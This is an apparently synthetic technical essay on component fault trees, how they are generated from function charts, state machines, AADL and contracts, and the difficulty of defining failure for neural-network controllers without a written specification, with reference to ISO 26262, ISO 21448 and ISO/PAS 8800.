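# Component fault trees for learned controllers that have no written functional specification

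## Fault trees, component fault trees and learned controllers

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how failures in the parts of a system can combine to cause a particular unwanted event, and how likely that event is. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced it in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, and it is now routine in the nuclear, aerospace, railway and car industries. A component fault tree is a later variant in which each component has its own piece of the tree. For conventional control software, tools can generate these pieces from a description of what the software should do. A neural network trained to do the same job comes with no such description, so the tools would need something else to work from.

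### From fault to hazard

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

Suppose a programmer types the wrong constant into a routine that converts a sensor's echo time into a distance. This fault is dormant until the routine runs and stores a wrong distance in memory, which is an error. If another instruction overwrites the value before anything uses it, the program does not fail. If the value reaches the program's output, the program has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the brake controller that reads the output. The chain continues from component to component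 until it stops, often because the designers built in redundancy, or reaches the edge of the system. There it may produce a hazard, which is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is a vehicle that does not slow down for an obstacle.

Defining failure requires knowing what correct service is. Avizienis and colleagues define correct service as service that implements the system's function, which is described by a functional specification. A service can fail because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the function. An analyst of ordinary software can therefore start from a written specification and question its adequacy later.

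### Gates, cut sets and probabilities

To build a fault tree, an analyst picks an unwanted top event, asks what could directly cause it, and asks the same about each cause. The analyst stops at basic events, which are failures that start inside a component and are not traced further. Gates join the events. An AND gate's output occurs if all of its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does. Each event either happens or does not, so if it matters that a brake works slightly late, the analyst has to make that a separate event.

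In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, their manual for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that a fault tree does not model everything that can go wrong. It covers only faults that contribute to its one top event and that the analyst considers realistic. Generating the tree automatically does not remove this limit, because the tree can then contain only the faults that its inputs describe.

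Analysts use a fault tree mainly to find its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it is enough to cause it. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst writes the tree as a Boolean formula, expands it into AND terms joined by OR, and removes every term that contains another.

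Probabilities come next. If the inputs to a gate are independent and occur with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

- for an AND gate, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- for an OR gate, P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The top event occurs whenever any minimal cut set does, so analysts often estimate its probability by adding up the probabilities of the cut sets. This rare-event approximation overestimates the true probability and is accurate only when the cut set probabilities are small. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014) gives the example of ten independent cut sets with probability 0.1 each, where the sum is 1 and the true probability is 0.65.

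Independence needs more care, because the gate formulas give wrong results when the same event feeds two branches. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme example of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The gate's output also has probability 0.1, but the formula gives 0.01.

Standard fault trees are coherent, which means that adding further failures to a cut set never stops the system from failing. Real systems can break this rule. For example, a failed safety valve can cause an explosion if the pump is working, but not if the pump has failed too. Some versions of the notation add a NOT gate for such cases.

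### Component fault trees

Classic fault trees are awkward to maintain for large systems. Their branches follow how one failure influences another, which may not match how engineers have divided the system into parts, so someone who replaces a sensor may have to search the whole tree for the places affected. *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees* (Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel, 2004) proposed dividing the tree according to the system's architecture. Each technical component gets its own element, which contains gates and basic events and has ports on its boundary. Connecting the ports produces the fault tree for the system. Teams can develop the elements separately and store them in libraries.

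Analysts attach named failures to these ports. An output failure mode is a way the value at a component's output can be wrong, such as "too high" or "omission" (no value arrives). An input failure mode is the same thing at an input. Where a data link joins two components, an output failure mode of the first feeds an input failure mode of the second. Inside the element, a propagation rule expresses each output failure mode as a Boolean formula over the input failure modes, and gates add any internal basic events that can cause the same failure. For a program that smooths a sensor reading and passes it on, the result might be: omission at the output = omission at the input OR the program crashes.

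In a component fault tree, a component can have several output failure modes, and several paths can start from one basic event. A shared cause therefore appears only once, whereas many classic fault trees repeat it on every branch.

Component fault trees are easier to organise than classic fault trees, but they can't express anything more. *ALFRED* (Höfig, Zeller and Heilmann, 2021) explains that an analyst can turn any component fault tree into a classic one by removing the input and output failure modes, which leaves only gates and basic events. The conversion is useful because safety authorities may still ask for the classic form. In *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2021) generated a classic tree this way for a control system with two cross-linked channels. The result was logically identical to the classic tree they already had, but it was hard to read.

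The same engineers, from Siemens and Bosch, report from two industrial systems that component fault trees made changes easier to locate and complicated redundancy easier to reason about. These are practitioners' judgements; they did not measure time saved or mistakes avoided. They like reuse but warn that moving an element into a new system without reconsidering its surroundings can be very risky. Commercial support is incomplete. Ansys' *Component Fault Trees (CFT)*, a help page for the company's medini analyze software, lists the feature as a beta whose cut-set calculations are not yet fully qualified.

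### Two processors and one power supply

*Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains* (Zeller and Montrone, 2021) describes a controller with two redundant processors and one shared power supply. The controller works as long as at least one processor does, and both processors need power. For illustration, suppose that over a year each processor fails with probability 0.01 and the power supply with probability 0.001.

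| Component | Input failure modes | Basic event and probability | Output failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | none | S: supply breaks down, 0.001 | no power = S |
| Processor 1 | no power | P1: processor breaks down, 0.01 | no result = P1 OR no power |
| Processor 2 | no power | P2: processor breaks down, 0.01 | no result = P2 OR no power |
| Controller | no result from processor 1, no result from processor 2 | none | unavailable = no result from processor 1 AND no result from processor 2 |

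The processors are of the same type, so the analyst models one and uses the element twice. Connecting the ports and substituting the formulas into one another gives

unavailable = (P1 OR S) AND (P2 OR S)

Expanding (P1 OR S) AND (P2 OR S) gives four terms: P1 AND P2, P1 AND S, S AND P2, and S. The two middle terms drop out because S alone is enough to cause the top event. The minimal cut sets are therefore {S} and {P1, P2}.

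Both processors fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the top event has probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0001) = 0.0010999. The rare-event approximation gives 0.0011, which is close enough. An analyst who worked up the tree gate by gate would calculate that each processor fails to give a result with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.01099, then square that to get about 0.00012. This is about a ninth of the correct value, because the calculation treats one power cut as two independent events that must coincide.

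The cut sets also show where to spend money. The supply accounts for about 90 per cent of the risk, so a second battery would help far more than a third processor. Zeller and Montrone assume that the supply fails only when two basic failures are present together, for instance in two redundant batteries. If each battery fails with probability 0.001, the cut set {S} is replaced by a pair with probability 0.000001, and the probability of the top event falls to about 0.0001. The analyst can calculate this by editing only the supply's element.

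The pair {P1, P2} remains, and its low figure depends on the processors failing independently. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn about cut sets made up of identical parts, because one manufacturing defect could disable every part.

### Where a network can sit

Every formula in the two-processor example came from knowing what the parts are for. Experts mostly supply this knowledge by hand, but *Automatic Generation of RAMS Analyses from Model-based Functional Descriptions* (Kaukewitsch, Papist and colleagues, 2020) takes it from a model of each component's specified behaviour.

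A learned controller is a neural network, trained from data or reward, whose outputs steer a physical system directly or through other software. The network is a long calculation of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, with many adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match recorded examples, or until the machine's behaviour scores highly on a measure the developers chose. Nobody has to write down what a given part of the calculation is for.

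Zeller and Montrone's main case study is a radio-controlled car with an emergency brake. Two ultrasonic sensors report obstacles to a braking controller, which is ordinary software. The controller brakes if either sensor detects an obstacle, and the failure logic follows almost directly from that rule. The car fails to brake only if both sensors miss the obstacle, and it brakes unnecessarily if either sensor reports one that is not there. These are the cut sets that Zeller and Montrone obtain. They assume that each sensor develops a failure that makes it miss obstacles at a rate of 50,000 per billion hours, and they treat the second sensor as a spare for the first. The emergency brake as a whole then fails at a rate of about 21 per billion hours.

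A neural network could do the perceiving in this car. A camera would replace the ultrasonic sensors, and the network would report from each image whether there is an obstacle ahead. The braking controller and its element in the tree would stay the same. The network's output failure modes already have names, "missed obstacle" and "false obstacle", because the conventional software downstream determines what a report means, and a person can check a report against the road. It is clear what a missed obstacle is, though its causes may still be hard to identify.

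Alternatively, the network could replace the braking controller, turning sensor readings into a brake command. This is a learned controller in the strict sense, and the sentence about one sensor being enough no longer applies. The trained network may brake on a report from either sensor, or its output at low speed may depend almost entirely on one of them. The wiring and ports are the same in both cases. The output failure modes are also less definite, since a command that comes half a second later than an engineer would have liked may or may not be a failure. The command can also be wrong when both sensors are healthy and the network is running exactly as built. Safety engineers call this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency.

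Some designs use one network to go from camera image to steering angle. That network is also a learned controller, but it is less convenient to analyse because it has no port between perception and control where the analyst could attach the failure mode "missed obstacle".

An analyst can still draw a box for the network, taking the ports from the wiring and falling back on the worst-case rule, under which any failure at any input can cause every failure at the output. In the braking car, however, this rule would make one blind sensor enough to lose the emergency brake, and the calculated failure rate would rise from about 21 per billion hours to at least 50,000, the rate for a single sensor. The box would still lack a basic event for wrong commands that arise with healthy inputs, and no data sheet would give the probability of that event.

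A more useful box needs formulas, which must be derived from some information about the controller. The developers of a learned controller have its weights, its training data or reward, its test records and usually a list of hazards for the surrounding system. Can any procedure turn these into propagation rules and basic events? If so, does each output failure mode of the network occur under exactly the combinations of events that satisfy its formula? A formula that omits a real cause makes the system look safer than it is, and one that includes causes that never operate hides redundancy that the system has.

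## How a component fault tree is generated from a software specification

Engineers often write control software for trains and factories as a diagram. In a continuous function chart, the programmer picks ready-made function blocks, such as a comparison or a logical OR, and links the outputs of some blocks to the inputs of others. The chart runs on a programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that operates the machinery. The chart also serves as a detailed specification, because each type of block has a fixed meaning and the links show which blocks receive each output.

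In *ArChes*, Zeller, Höfig and Schwinn (2021) describe a procedure that generates component fault trees from such charts. They write that safety analysts mostly treat control software as a black box, and that building and updating a failure model of its internals by hand takes a great deal of work. The procedure replaces this manual work by deriving the model from the chart.

### From chart to tree

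The program first creates an empty element for each chart. The chart's inputs and outputs become the element's ports, and the program joins an output of one element to an input of another if they have the same name.

It then attaches failure modes to the ports, using only the data type of each port:

| Data type of the port | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Boolean (true or false) | false positive, false negative, omission, commission, too early, too late |
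| Integer, decimal number or time | too high, too low, omission, commission, too early, too late |

A false positive is a "true" where "false" would be correct, and a false negative is the reverse. A commission, the opposite of an omission, is a value that arrives when none was due. At this stage the failure modes don't depend on what a signal stands for, so a speed and a temperature get the same six. This loses some detail. For example, a reading that freezes at its last value has no failure mode of its own, and counts as too high or too low depending on the correct value at that moment.

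The last step is to connect the input failure modes to the output failure modes. Each type of function block has a prewritten set of propagation rules, one for each failure mode of the block's output. The program looks up the rules for every block in the chart and creates the gates they specify. It then joins the gates along the chart's links, working back from the output failure modes to the inputs.

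### Three blocks and a train door

Zeller and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a chart of three blocks. A comparison block takes a number and outputs true if the number is at or below a fixed setpoint. An OR block takes two Boolean signals and outputs true if at least one is true. An AND block takes the outputs of these two blocks, and its result is the chart's output.

The signals in the example have neutral names such as "BoolValue1". To make it concrete, suppose that the chart controls the doors of a train. The number is the train's speed, the setpoint is 3 km/h, and the Boolean signals come from a button in the driver's cab and a button used by the conductor. The output releases the doors:

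release = (speed ≤ 3 km/h) AND (driver's button OR conductor's button)

The table below gives the rules for the three types of block. "Either" means that the same failure mode at either input is enough, and "both" means that it has to be present at both inputs. The AND block has two columns because Siemens' *Method and apparatus for automatically generating a component fault tree*, a patent on the same procedure granted in 2018, connects its gates differently. (The patent's AND block has a third input, which the table leaves out.)

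| Failure at the block's output | Comparison block | OR block | AND block in the paper | AND block in the patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false positive | input too low | either | both | both |
| false negative | input too high | both | either input a false *positive* | either |
| omission | omission | both | both | either |
| commission | commission | either | either | both |
| too early | too early | either | either | both |
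| too late | too late | both | both | either |

The paper's false-negative rule for the AND block is apparently a misprint. If both inputs should be true and one of them reads false, the output is wrongly false without any false positive. The patent's wiring feeds false negatives into this gate. The paper's last four rules for the AND block are identical to those for the OR block, which also looks like a mistake. The doors can open only once both conditions hold, so one late signal is enough to delay the release, as in the patent.

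With the patent's wiring, substituting the rules into one another gives these formulas for the two wrong values of the door release:

- false positive = speed too low AND (driver's button false positive OR conductor's button false positive)
- false negative = speed too high OR (driver's button false negative AND conductor's button false negative)

The complete element has 18 input failure modes, six output failure modes and 12 gates. The OR block and the AND block contribute six gates each. The comparison block has none because each of its output failure modes has a single cause.

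### Testing the rules against truth tables

A block with two Boolean inputs has few enough cases to check these formulas completely. There are four possible combinations of correct input values and four of actual input values, which makes 16 cases. Both inputs are correct in four of them. The table shows the other twelve for the OR block, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Inputs should be | Inputs are | Output should be | Output is | Actual failure | Failure according to the rules |
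|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | false positive | false positive |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | false positive | false positive |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | false positive | false positive |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | false negative | **none** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | none | false positive |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | none | false positive |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | false negative | **none** |
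| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | none | false positive |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | none | false positive |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | false negative | false negative |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | none | none |

The output is wrong in six cases, and the rules account for four of them. They also predict four false positives that do not occur, because the other input should have been true anyway. These extra failures only make the system look less safe than it is. It is more worrying that the rules miss the two false negatives in bold. In both, one input is false when it should be true, and the other is correctly false. One wrong input is enough to cause the failure, but the rule requires two.

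The AND block has the same gap with true and false exchanged. If one input is correctly true and the other is wrongly true, the output is a false positive with a single cause, but the rule again requires two causes.

Both gaps affect the train doors. Suppose the driver presses the button while the train is rolling into the station at 20 km/h. This is not a component failure, and the speed check is there to keep the doors shut. But if the speed sensor has failed and reads zero, the doors open while the train is moving. The generated tree includes this outcome only when the speed reading is too low and a button signal is also wrong. Similarly, if only the conductor presses a button and its contact is broken, the doors stay shut at the platform, but the tree includes this outcome only when both buttons fail.

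The generated tree can greatly underestimate the probability of a hazard. Suppose that at each stop the speed reading is too low with probability 0.001, each button signal is falsely true with probability 0.001, and these errors are independent. The tree then gives a probability of about 0.000002 for doors opening on a moving train. If the driver presses early at one stop in ten, the true probability is about 0.0001, roughly fifty times higher. An analyst using the tree would also miss that the speed sensor is a single point of failure.

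The rules for false positives and false negatives are exactly right in a common situation, when both inputs carry the same signal. The inputs should then always be equal, which leaves only the top three and bottom three rows of the table, and the rules are correct in all six. Redundant sensors are like this, including the two in the braking car, which look for the same obstacle. The rules seem to come from thinking about redundancy, where an OR block combines two reports of one fact, but the OR block in the train combines two different facts.

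The correct formula therefore depends on how the input signals are related in the world outside the software, and the type of block does not settle this. One could write a cautious rule, in which either input is enough for every failure. This would never leave out a cause, but it would also hide the redundancy in the braking car. A more exact rule for a false negative at the OR block is

false negative = (both inputs false negatives) OR (one input a false negative AND the other correctly false)

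The problem with this formula is that "correctly false" is not a failure. In *Fault Tree Analysis of KNICS RPS Software*, a study of the software that shuts down a Korean nuclear reactor, Park, Koh and colleagues note that conventional fault trees allow only faults as events. They relax this rule for software and allow ordinary logic conditions as events too. An analyst who does the same must also find out how often the condition holds, for example how often drivers press the button early.

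Simulation can catch mistakes of this kind, with some luck. *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations* (Reiter, Zeller and colleagues, 2021) checks hand-made trees by running a simulated system twice, once without faults and once with the faults from a cut set, and comparing the outputs. The example is an assistant that reads speed-limit signs from a camera and advises the driver on saving energy. The analysts had written that corrupted pixels could lead to wrong advice. When the engineers blacked out a horizontal strip of the image, the system instead recognised the sign only when the car was closer, at 29.1 seconds rather than 28.8. The analysts had overlooked that corrupted pixels could lead to late information, and they added this path to the tree.

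If engineers tested the OR block in this way, they would break one button signal and expect the doors to open anyway. If the driver and the conductor both press their buttons in the simulated run, the doors open and the rule passes. The engineers would find the gap only in a run where just one of them presses.

### Missing rules and missing basic events

Charts can contain types of block for which nobody has written rules. ArChes then falls back on the worst-case rule, which has the same form for every output failure mode:

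output failure mode = (any failure mode of input 1) OR (any failure mode of input 2) OR …

A block with two Boolean inputs has twelve input failure modes, so each of its six output failure modes gets twelve possible causes. A late signal at one input can then cause an output that is too early. As with the network in the braking car, any upstream redundancy that relies on the block disappears from the cut sets.

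The worst-case rule covers everything that can go wrong with the inputs, but like the other rules, it assumes that the block itself works. ArChes generates gates and the connections between them, but no basic events. If all the inputs are correct, every formula in the generated element evaluates to false, and the output cannot fail in the model.

The tree for the train doors therefore has no event for a wrong setpoint. The comparison block has a second input for the setpoint, but none of the block's rules refers to that input. If the programmer typed 30 instead of 3, the doors would open at 30 km/h even with every sensor working. The tree also has no event for a link drawn to the wrong block or an OR block used in place of an AND block. The procedure treats the chart as the definition of what the software should do, so it would convert the faulty chart into a tree without reporting an error.

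Basic events for physical parts, which wear out, can come from data sheets. Software does not wear out, and the Software Engineering Institute (2016) points out in its guide to a language for modelling errors that all software faults come from design and coding. The institute adds that software cannot be assumed to be free of defects. An analyst who leaves basic events for the software out of the tree implicitly makes that assumption. The analyst can add them by hand, but it is hard to assign a probability to a mistyped setpoint.

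Park and colleagues also prepare a small piece of fault tree for each type of function block, but their pieces include plausible faults inside the block as well as failures that arrive from outside. They start from the reactor's failure to shut down when it should and work backwards through the diagram, looking for a contradiction that rules the failure out. In one module, they instead found a logic error that earlier document reviews and a formal verification had missed. The signal that should have ordered the shutdown kept switching between 0 and 1 for as long as the shutdown condition held.

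ArChes has no comparable result. Zeller and colleagues work through the three-block chart but report no experiment, so they do not measure how well the generated trees match the behaviour of real control software. They suggest comparing the generated tree with the one that safety engineers drew by hand earlier in the project, which is a sensible use that does not require the generated tree to be perfect. A disagreement between the two would be worth investigating whichever tree is wrong.

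### Generators that start from other models

Function charts are only one possible starting point. Berres, Bittner and Zeller write in *Towards Standardizing the Generation of Component Fault Trees* that the existing procedures, which developed in different industries, vary widely and that none is standard. The procedures differ mainly in where the failure logic comes from.

#### State machines

Kaukewitsch and colleagues generate classic fault trees from state machines, diagrams of the conditions a component can be in. Each component has a normal state, with a formula for its correct output, and several failure states that an engineer adds by hand. In their example, three fire detectors report over cables to a controller. A detector can miss a fire, raise a false alarm or detect its own fault.

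The analyst specifies the situation at the edge of the system, for example "infrared radiation at all three detectors, but no alarm from the controller". The program then works backwards from the controller. Failure states that produce the unwanted output on their own go under an OR gate. If the controller's logic produces that output only for a combination of inputs, the corresponding failures go under an AND gate. The program leaves out failure states that cannot occur in the chosen situation, such as a false alarm during a fire.

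One version of the controller raises the alarm if any of the three detectors does. In its generated tree, a fire is missed only if all three detectors miss it. Another version takes a majority vote, and in its tree a fire is missed if any two of the three miss it. The engineers changed only the formula in the controller's normal state, and the failure logic was derived from that formula without a separate propagation rule for voting.

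This procedure avoids the gap in the OR rule because the analyst has to specify the correct inputs. In the example, all three detectors face the same fire, so requiring all of them to fail is correct. Suppose instead that only one detector is close enough to the fire. A miss by that detector alone would silence the first controller. The voting controller would stay silent even with every component working, and a tree built from component failures has no event for that. The analyst has to think of such situations and run the program again for each one. Kaukewitsch and colleagues also limit their method to components with simple logic between inputs and outputs, and leave behaviour over time for future work.

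#### Architecture models

The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a standard notation for describing which programs run on which processors and how they communicate. It includes little detail about what the programs compute. An extension for errors lets engineers attach an error model to each component. The model lists the states the component can fail into, the events that cause it to enter them, and the errors it passes on.

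*Automatic Generation of Static Fault Trees from AADL Models* (Joshi, Vestal and Binns) describes a tool that follows the connections in an AADL model and assembles a fault tree from the error models. In the paper's example, two copies of a program run on two processors joined by a data bus. Corrupted data on the bus can come from a fault in the bus or in either processor. The tool derives these paths from the processors' connections to the bus, whereas an engineer drawing the tree by hand might well forget one.

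An engineer has to write down what a program does with bad data, because the tool does not work this out. In the example, the rule is that a program ignores errors as long as one of its two inputs is free of them. This has the same form as the ArChes rule for a false negative at an OR block, but here the engineer writes it for a particular component and can know whether its inputs carry the same information. The later version of the extension that the Software Engineering Institute describes also allows rules that require some input to have no error. This would still not be quite enough for the train doors, because the formula has to distinguish a correctly true input from a correctly false one.

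Joshi and colleagues warn that the tree will omit any failure mode that the error language cannot express. Otherwise, the tree is only as good as the error models, which engineers write from their own understanding of each component. The approach has spread despite these limits, and fault tree generation is now part of OSATE, the main open-source tool for AADL (Delange, *EMF-based Fault-Tree Analysis Tool*).

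#### Contracts

Contracts require the least knowledge of a component's internals. A contract pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component meets as long as the assumption holds. In *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues define failure in terms of these contracts. A component has an output failure if it breaks its guarantee and an input failure if its surroundings break its assumption.

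The example is the wheel brake of an aircraft. Its contract guarantees that the brake is eventually applied whenever the pilot presses a pedal, on the assumption that the two pedal signals agree and the electrical and hydraulic supplies are working. The wheel brake contains a normal, an alternate and an emergency brake system, each with its own contract. The emergency system's contract has no assumption.

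The engineers first prove that the three inner contracts together imply the outer one. The program then gives each contract a switch that turns it off, and searches for the smallest sets of switches that allow the outer guarantee to be broken. These sets supply the gates:

brake fails = (normal fails AND alternate fails AND emergency fails) OR (supplies or pedal signals fail AND emergency fails)

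This rule follows from the contracts, without anyone having written it. Repeating the procedure inside each of the three systems adds further levels to the tree. The resulting tree matched one from an aviation guideline almost event for event. As the number of possible faults in the model rose from 9 to 29, the time to generate the tree stayed at 1.8 seconds, while the time for an older method that searches the whole system at once rose from about 3 seconds to almost ten minutes.

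This method tends to err on the safe side. Bozzano and colleagues prove that every cut set of the system, as the contracts of its lowest-level components describe it, satisfies the formula of the generated tree. The tree can also contain combinations that are harmless in practice. For instance, it includes a loss of power as a failure of the contract even if the actual brake works without power. ArChes can err in the dangerous direction, as the train door example shows.

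The tree depends on the wording of the contracts. An earlier specification of the same brake had two redundant control units, each of which guaranteed to send the braking command *or* to report itself as invalid. A unit that broke this guarantee could report itself as valid and never brake, so the generated tree showed each unit as a single point of failure, in conflict with the aviation guideline. Bozzano and colleagues split the guarantee into one contract for braking and another for reporting, and the single points of failure disappeared. The brake's guarantee also uses the word "eventually", so a brake that acts ten seconds late still satisfies its contract, and the tree has no failure for the delay unless someone adds a time limit.

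Contracts look attractive for a component whose inner workings nobody understands, such as a neural network, provided someone can find a contract that the network satisfies.

#### Behavioural models

If there is a precise model of a component's behaviour, a program can also compute which input faults the component tolerates. In *Tool Support for Incremental Failure Mode and Effects Analysis of Component-Based Systems*, Elmqvist and Nadjm-Tehrani did this for the leak detection system in the hydraulics of the Gripen fighter aircraft. They let each of 18 Boolean signals take a wrong value at any time and used a model checker, a program that examines every behaviour a model allows, to see whether a safety property could be violated. No single fault or pair of faults in the system could violate it. The output is a table of failures and their effects rather than a fault tree, but the propagation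 problem is the same.

They then replaced one component with a version that had a missing check. The program recomputed the component's table and flagged the rows that had changed, which a library of hand-written rules would not do. Where the analysis has not established that a component tolerates a fault, the program enters "Unknown" in the table and leaves the effect for an engineer to investigate. In ArChes, by contrast, a block without rules gets the worst-case rule, and someone reading only the finished tree cannot tell whether an engineer considered a cause or the program filled it in.

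### What every generator needs

Some of what these programs use is easy to get for any component, including a neural network. Ports, data types and connections are all visible from the outside, and ArChes needs nothing else until it comes to the propagation rules. Beyond these, every generator consumes the following:

- A reference for correct output. Without one, "too high" and "false negative" have no meaning. ArChes uses the function chart, Kaukewitsch and colleagues use the formula in a component's normal state, and Bozzano and colleagues use its guarantee. In AADL, the reference is usually in the head of the engineer who writes the error model.
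- Blocks with a fixed meaning. An OR block does the same thing in every chart, so a rule written for it once can serve in thousands of places. A larger component needs at least a stable description of its job, such as a contract, that stays true when the component moves to another system.
- A rule for each block that gives its output failures in terms of its input failures. An engineer can write the rule, or a program can derive it from a contract or a model of the block's behaviour. As the OR block shows, writing the rule can also require knowledge of how the inputs are related in the world.

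## What counts as a failure when no document states the correct output

Every generator needs a reference for correct output, and this is the first input that a learned controller lacks. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines even the word "error" in terms of such a reference. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for users of its software, describes an error as a mismatch between an actual value and the "true, specified, or theoretically correct value".

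An engineer can check a speed reading against the train's true speed, a door release against the specified rule, and a computed square root against the correct answer. A brake command from a learned controller is harder to check because it doesn't report a fact, nobody has written a rule for it, and physics usually allows more than one good command.

Sources also differ on whether a failure requires a fault. In the Ansys glossary, a component fails when it can no longer perform a function as required, and a note adds that an incorrect specification can therefore lead to a failure. *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, a guide from the engineering company eInfochips, uses a narrower definition, apparently from the standard's 2018 edition, in which a failure must be due to a fault. A network that misses a pedestrian while running exactly as built has failed under the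 broad definition, but under the narrow one somebody first has to find a fault, perhaps in the training data.

### Perception, control and prediction

A perception network detects objects that exist independently of it, so its outputs can be compared with true values. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) uses the example of a network that recognises road signs. The network must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. A surveyor could check both requirements by measuring the sign's position.

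Even here, the analyst has to decide what to count. Missing a sign in a single frame is an error, but the requirement allows some misses because the vehicle gets many frames of each sign. The fault tree should probably use the event "sign missed for so long that the vehicle cannot stop in time". Hawkins also translates the requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed signs, so it does not give the rate of any one failure mode. The analyst needs separate rates because the consequences differ: a missed sign can send the car across a junction, while a false one can get it hit from behind.

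The number of failures a requirement allows can depend heavily on the unit used to count them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives requirements for software that judges whether a car is on a road suitable for hands-off driving. The software must be right at least 99 per cent of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and update its confidence at least five times a second. At five updates a second, it makes 180,000 updates in ten hours. If each update counts as a classification, the 99 per cent requirement allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the ten-hour limit allows one.

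For planning and control, many outputs can be acceptable. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle 50 metres away can brake at 4 m/s² immediately, or wait 1.25 seconds and brake at 8 m/s². The reference is then a set of commands. The acceptable decelerations at a given moment usually form a range, so "too low" can mean below the bottom of that range. Acceptable steering commands may not form a range. If the car can pass an obstacle on either side, it can steer left or right but not go straight ahead. Going straight is too far right compared with one acceptable command and too far left compared with the other, so the standard failure modes for a number do not describe it. The analyst would need a new failure mode, such as "does not avoid".

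Even a full record of what happened may not show whether a prediction network failed. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.3 that a pedestrian will step into the road, and the pedestrian does. The prediction may still have been the best one possible. Over 1,000 such cases, about 300 pedestrians should step out if the probabilities are accurate, and a count of 600 would show that they are too low. But the count assesses all 1,000 predictions together, and a fault tree needs an event that either happens or does not on a given occasion.

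Whether a prediction counts as a failure also depends on which cases the analyst groups together. If half of the pedestrians are children, who step out half the time, and the rest are adults, who step out a tenth of the time, a constant prediction of 0.3 is right on average but wrong for both groups. The analyst can get a usable event by defining it one component downstream, for example as "the pedestrian steps out and the car has not slowed down". Bad luck can cause that event as well as bad predictions.

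### Wrong outputs from a component that works as built

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended behaviour of a system is safe and deals with departures from it. ISO (2022) published a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It is built on the following terms:

- A performance insufficiency is a limit on what a component can do, such as the range of a sensor.
- An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the requirements, for instance a cruise control specification that is incomplete about the distance to the car in front.
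- A functional insufficiency is either of these.
- A triggering condition is a circumstance in the driving scenario that activates the insufficiency.

In the standard's example, an automatic emergency brake on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign led to the mistake. ISO calls the resulting wrong output of a single component an output insufficiency.

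This translates naturally into fault-tree gates. In another of ISO's examples, a car steers itself while the driver supervises, and a camera checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm requires a situation that makes the car steer wrongly, a situation that makes the camera miss an inattentive driver, and a driver who is inattentive. An analyst would join these three conditions with an AND gate. ISO also distinguishes single-point from multiple-point functional insufficiencies, much as a fault tree distinguishes cut sets with one member from larger ones. An extended component fault tree can combine an insufficiency and its triggering condition into one event, called a deficiency.

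ISO's definitions do not require a correct value for each component's output. A limitation counts as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, or to the vehicle's inability to cope with foreseeable misuse. A network that confuses cows with horses but makes the car brake for both has no functional insufficiency in this sense. Until someone establishes the link to a hazard, ISO calls the limitation a *potential* functional insufficiency. An analyst who is still building the fault tree mostly has potential ones, since the purpose of the tree is to find those links.

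Written requirements for networks can be insufficient. Hawkins' requirement on false stop signs is that the network shall not detect an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this permits false detections in 99 frames out of 100, though the intended limit was presumably 1 in 100.

The two kinds of insufficiency are also harder to tell apart when training data take the place of a specification. ISO's example of an insufficient specification is one that leaves out an uncommon road sign. If the sign is missing from the training images instead, one analyst could call this a gap in the specification and another could call it a limit on the network's performance. The event in the fault tree would be the same, but the first reading might lead a team to revise its data requirements and the second to look for a better network.

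### What the newer standards ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI components and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers learned controllers that do not depend on awareness of the surroundings, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance.

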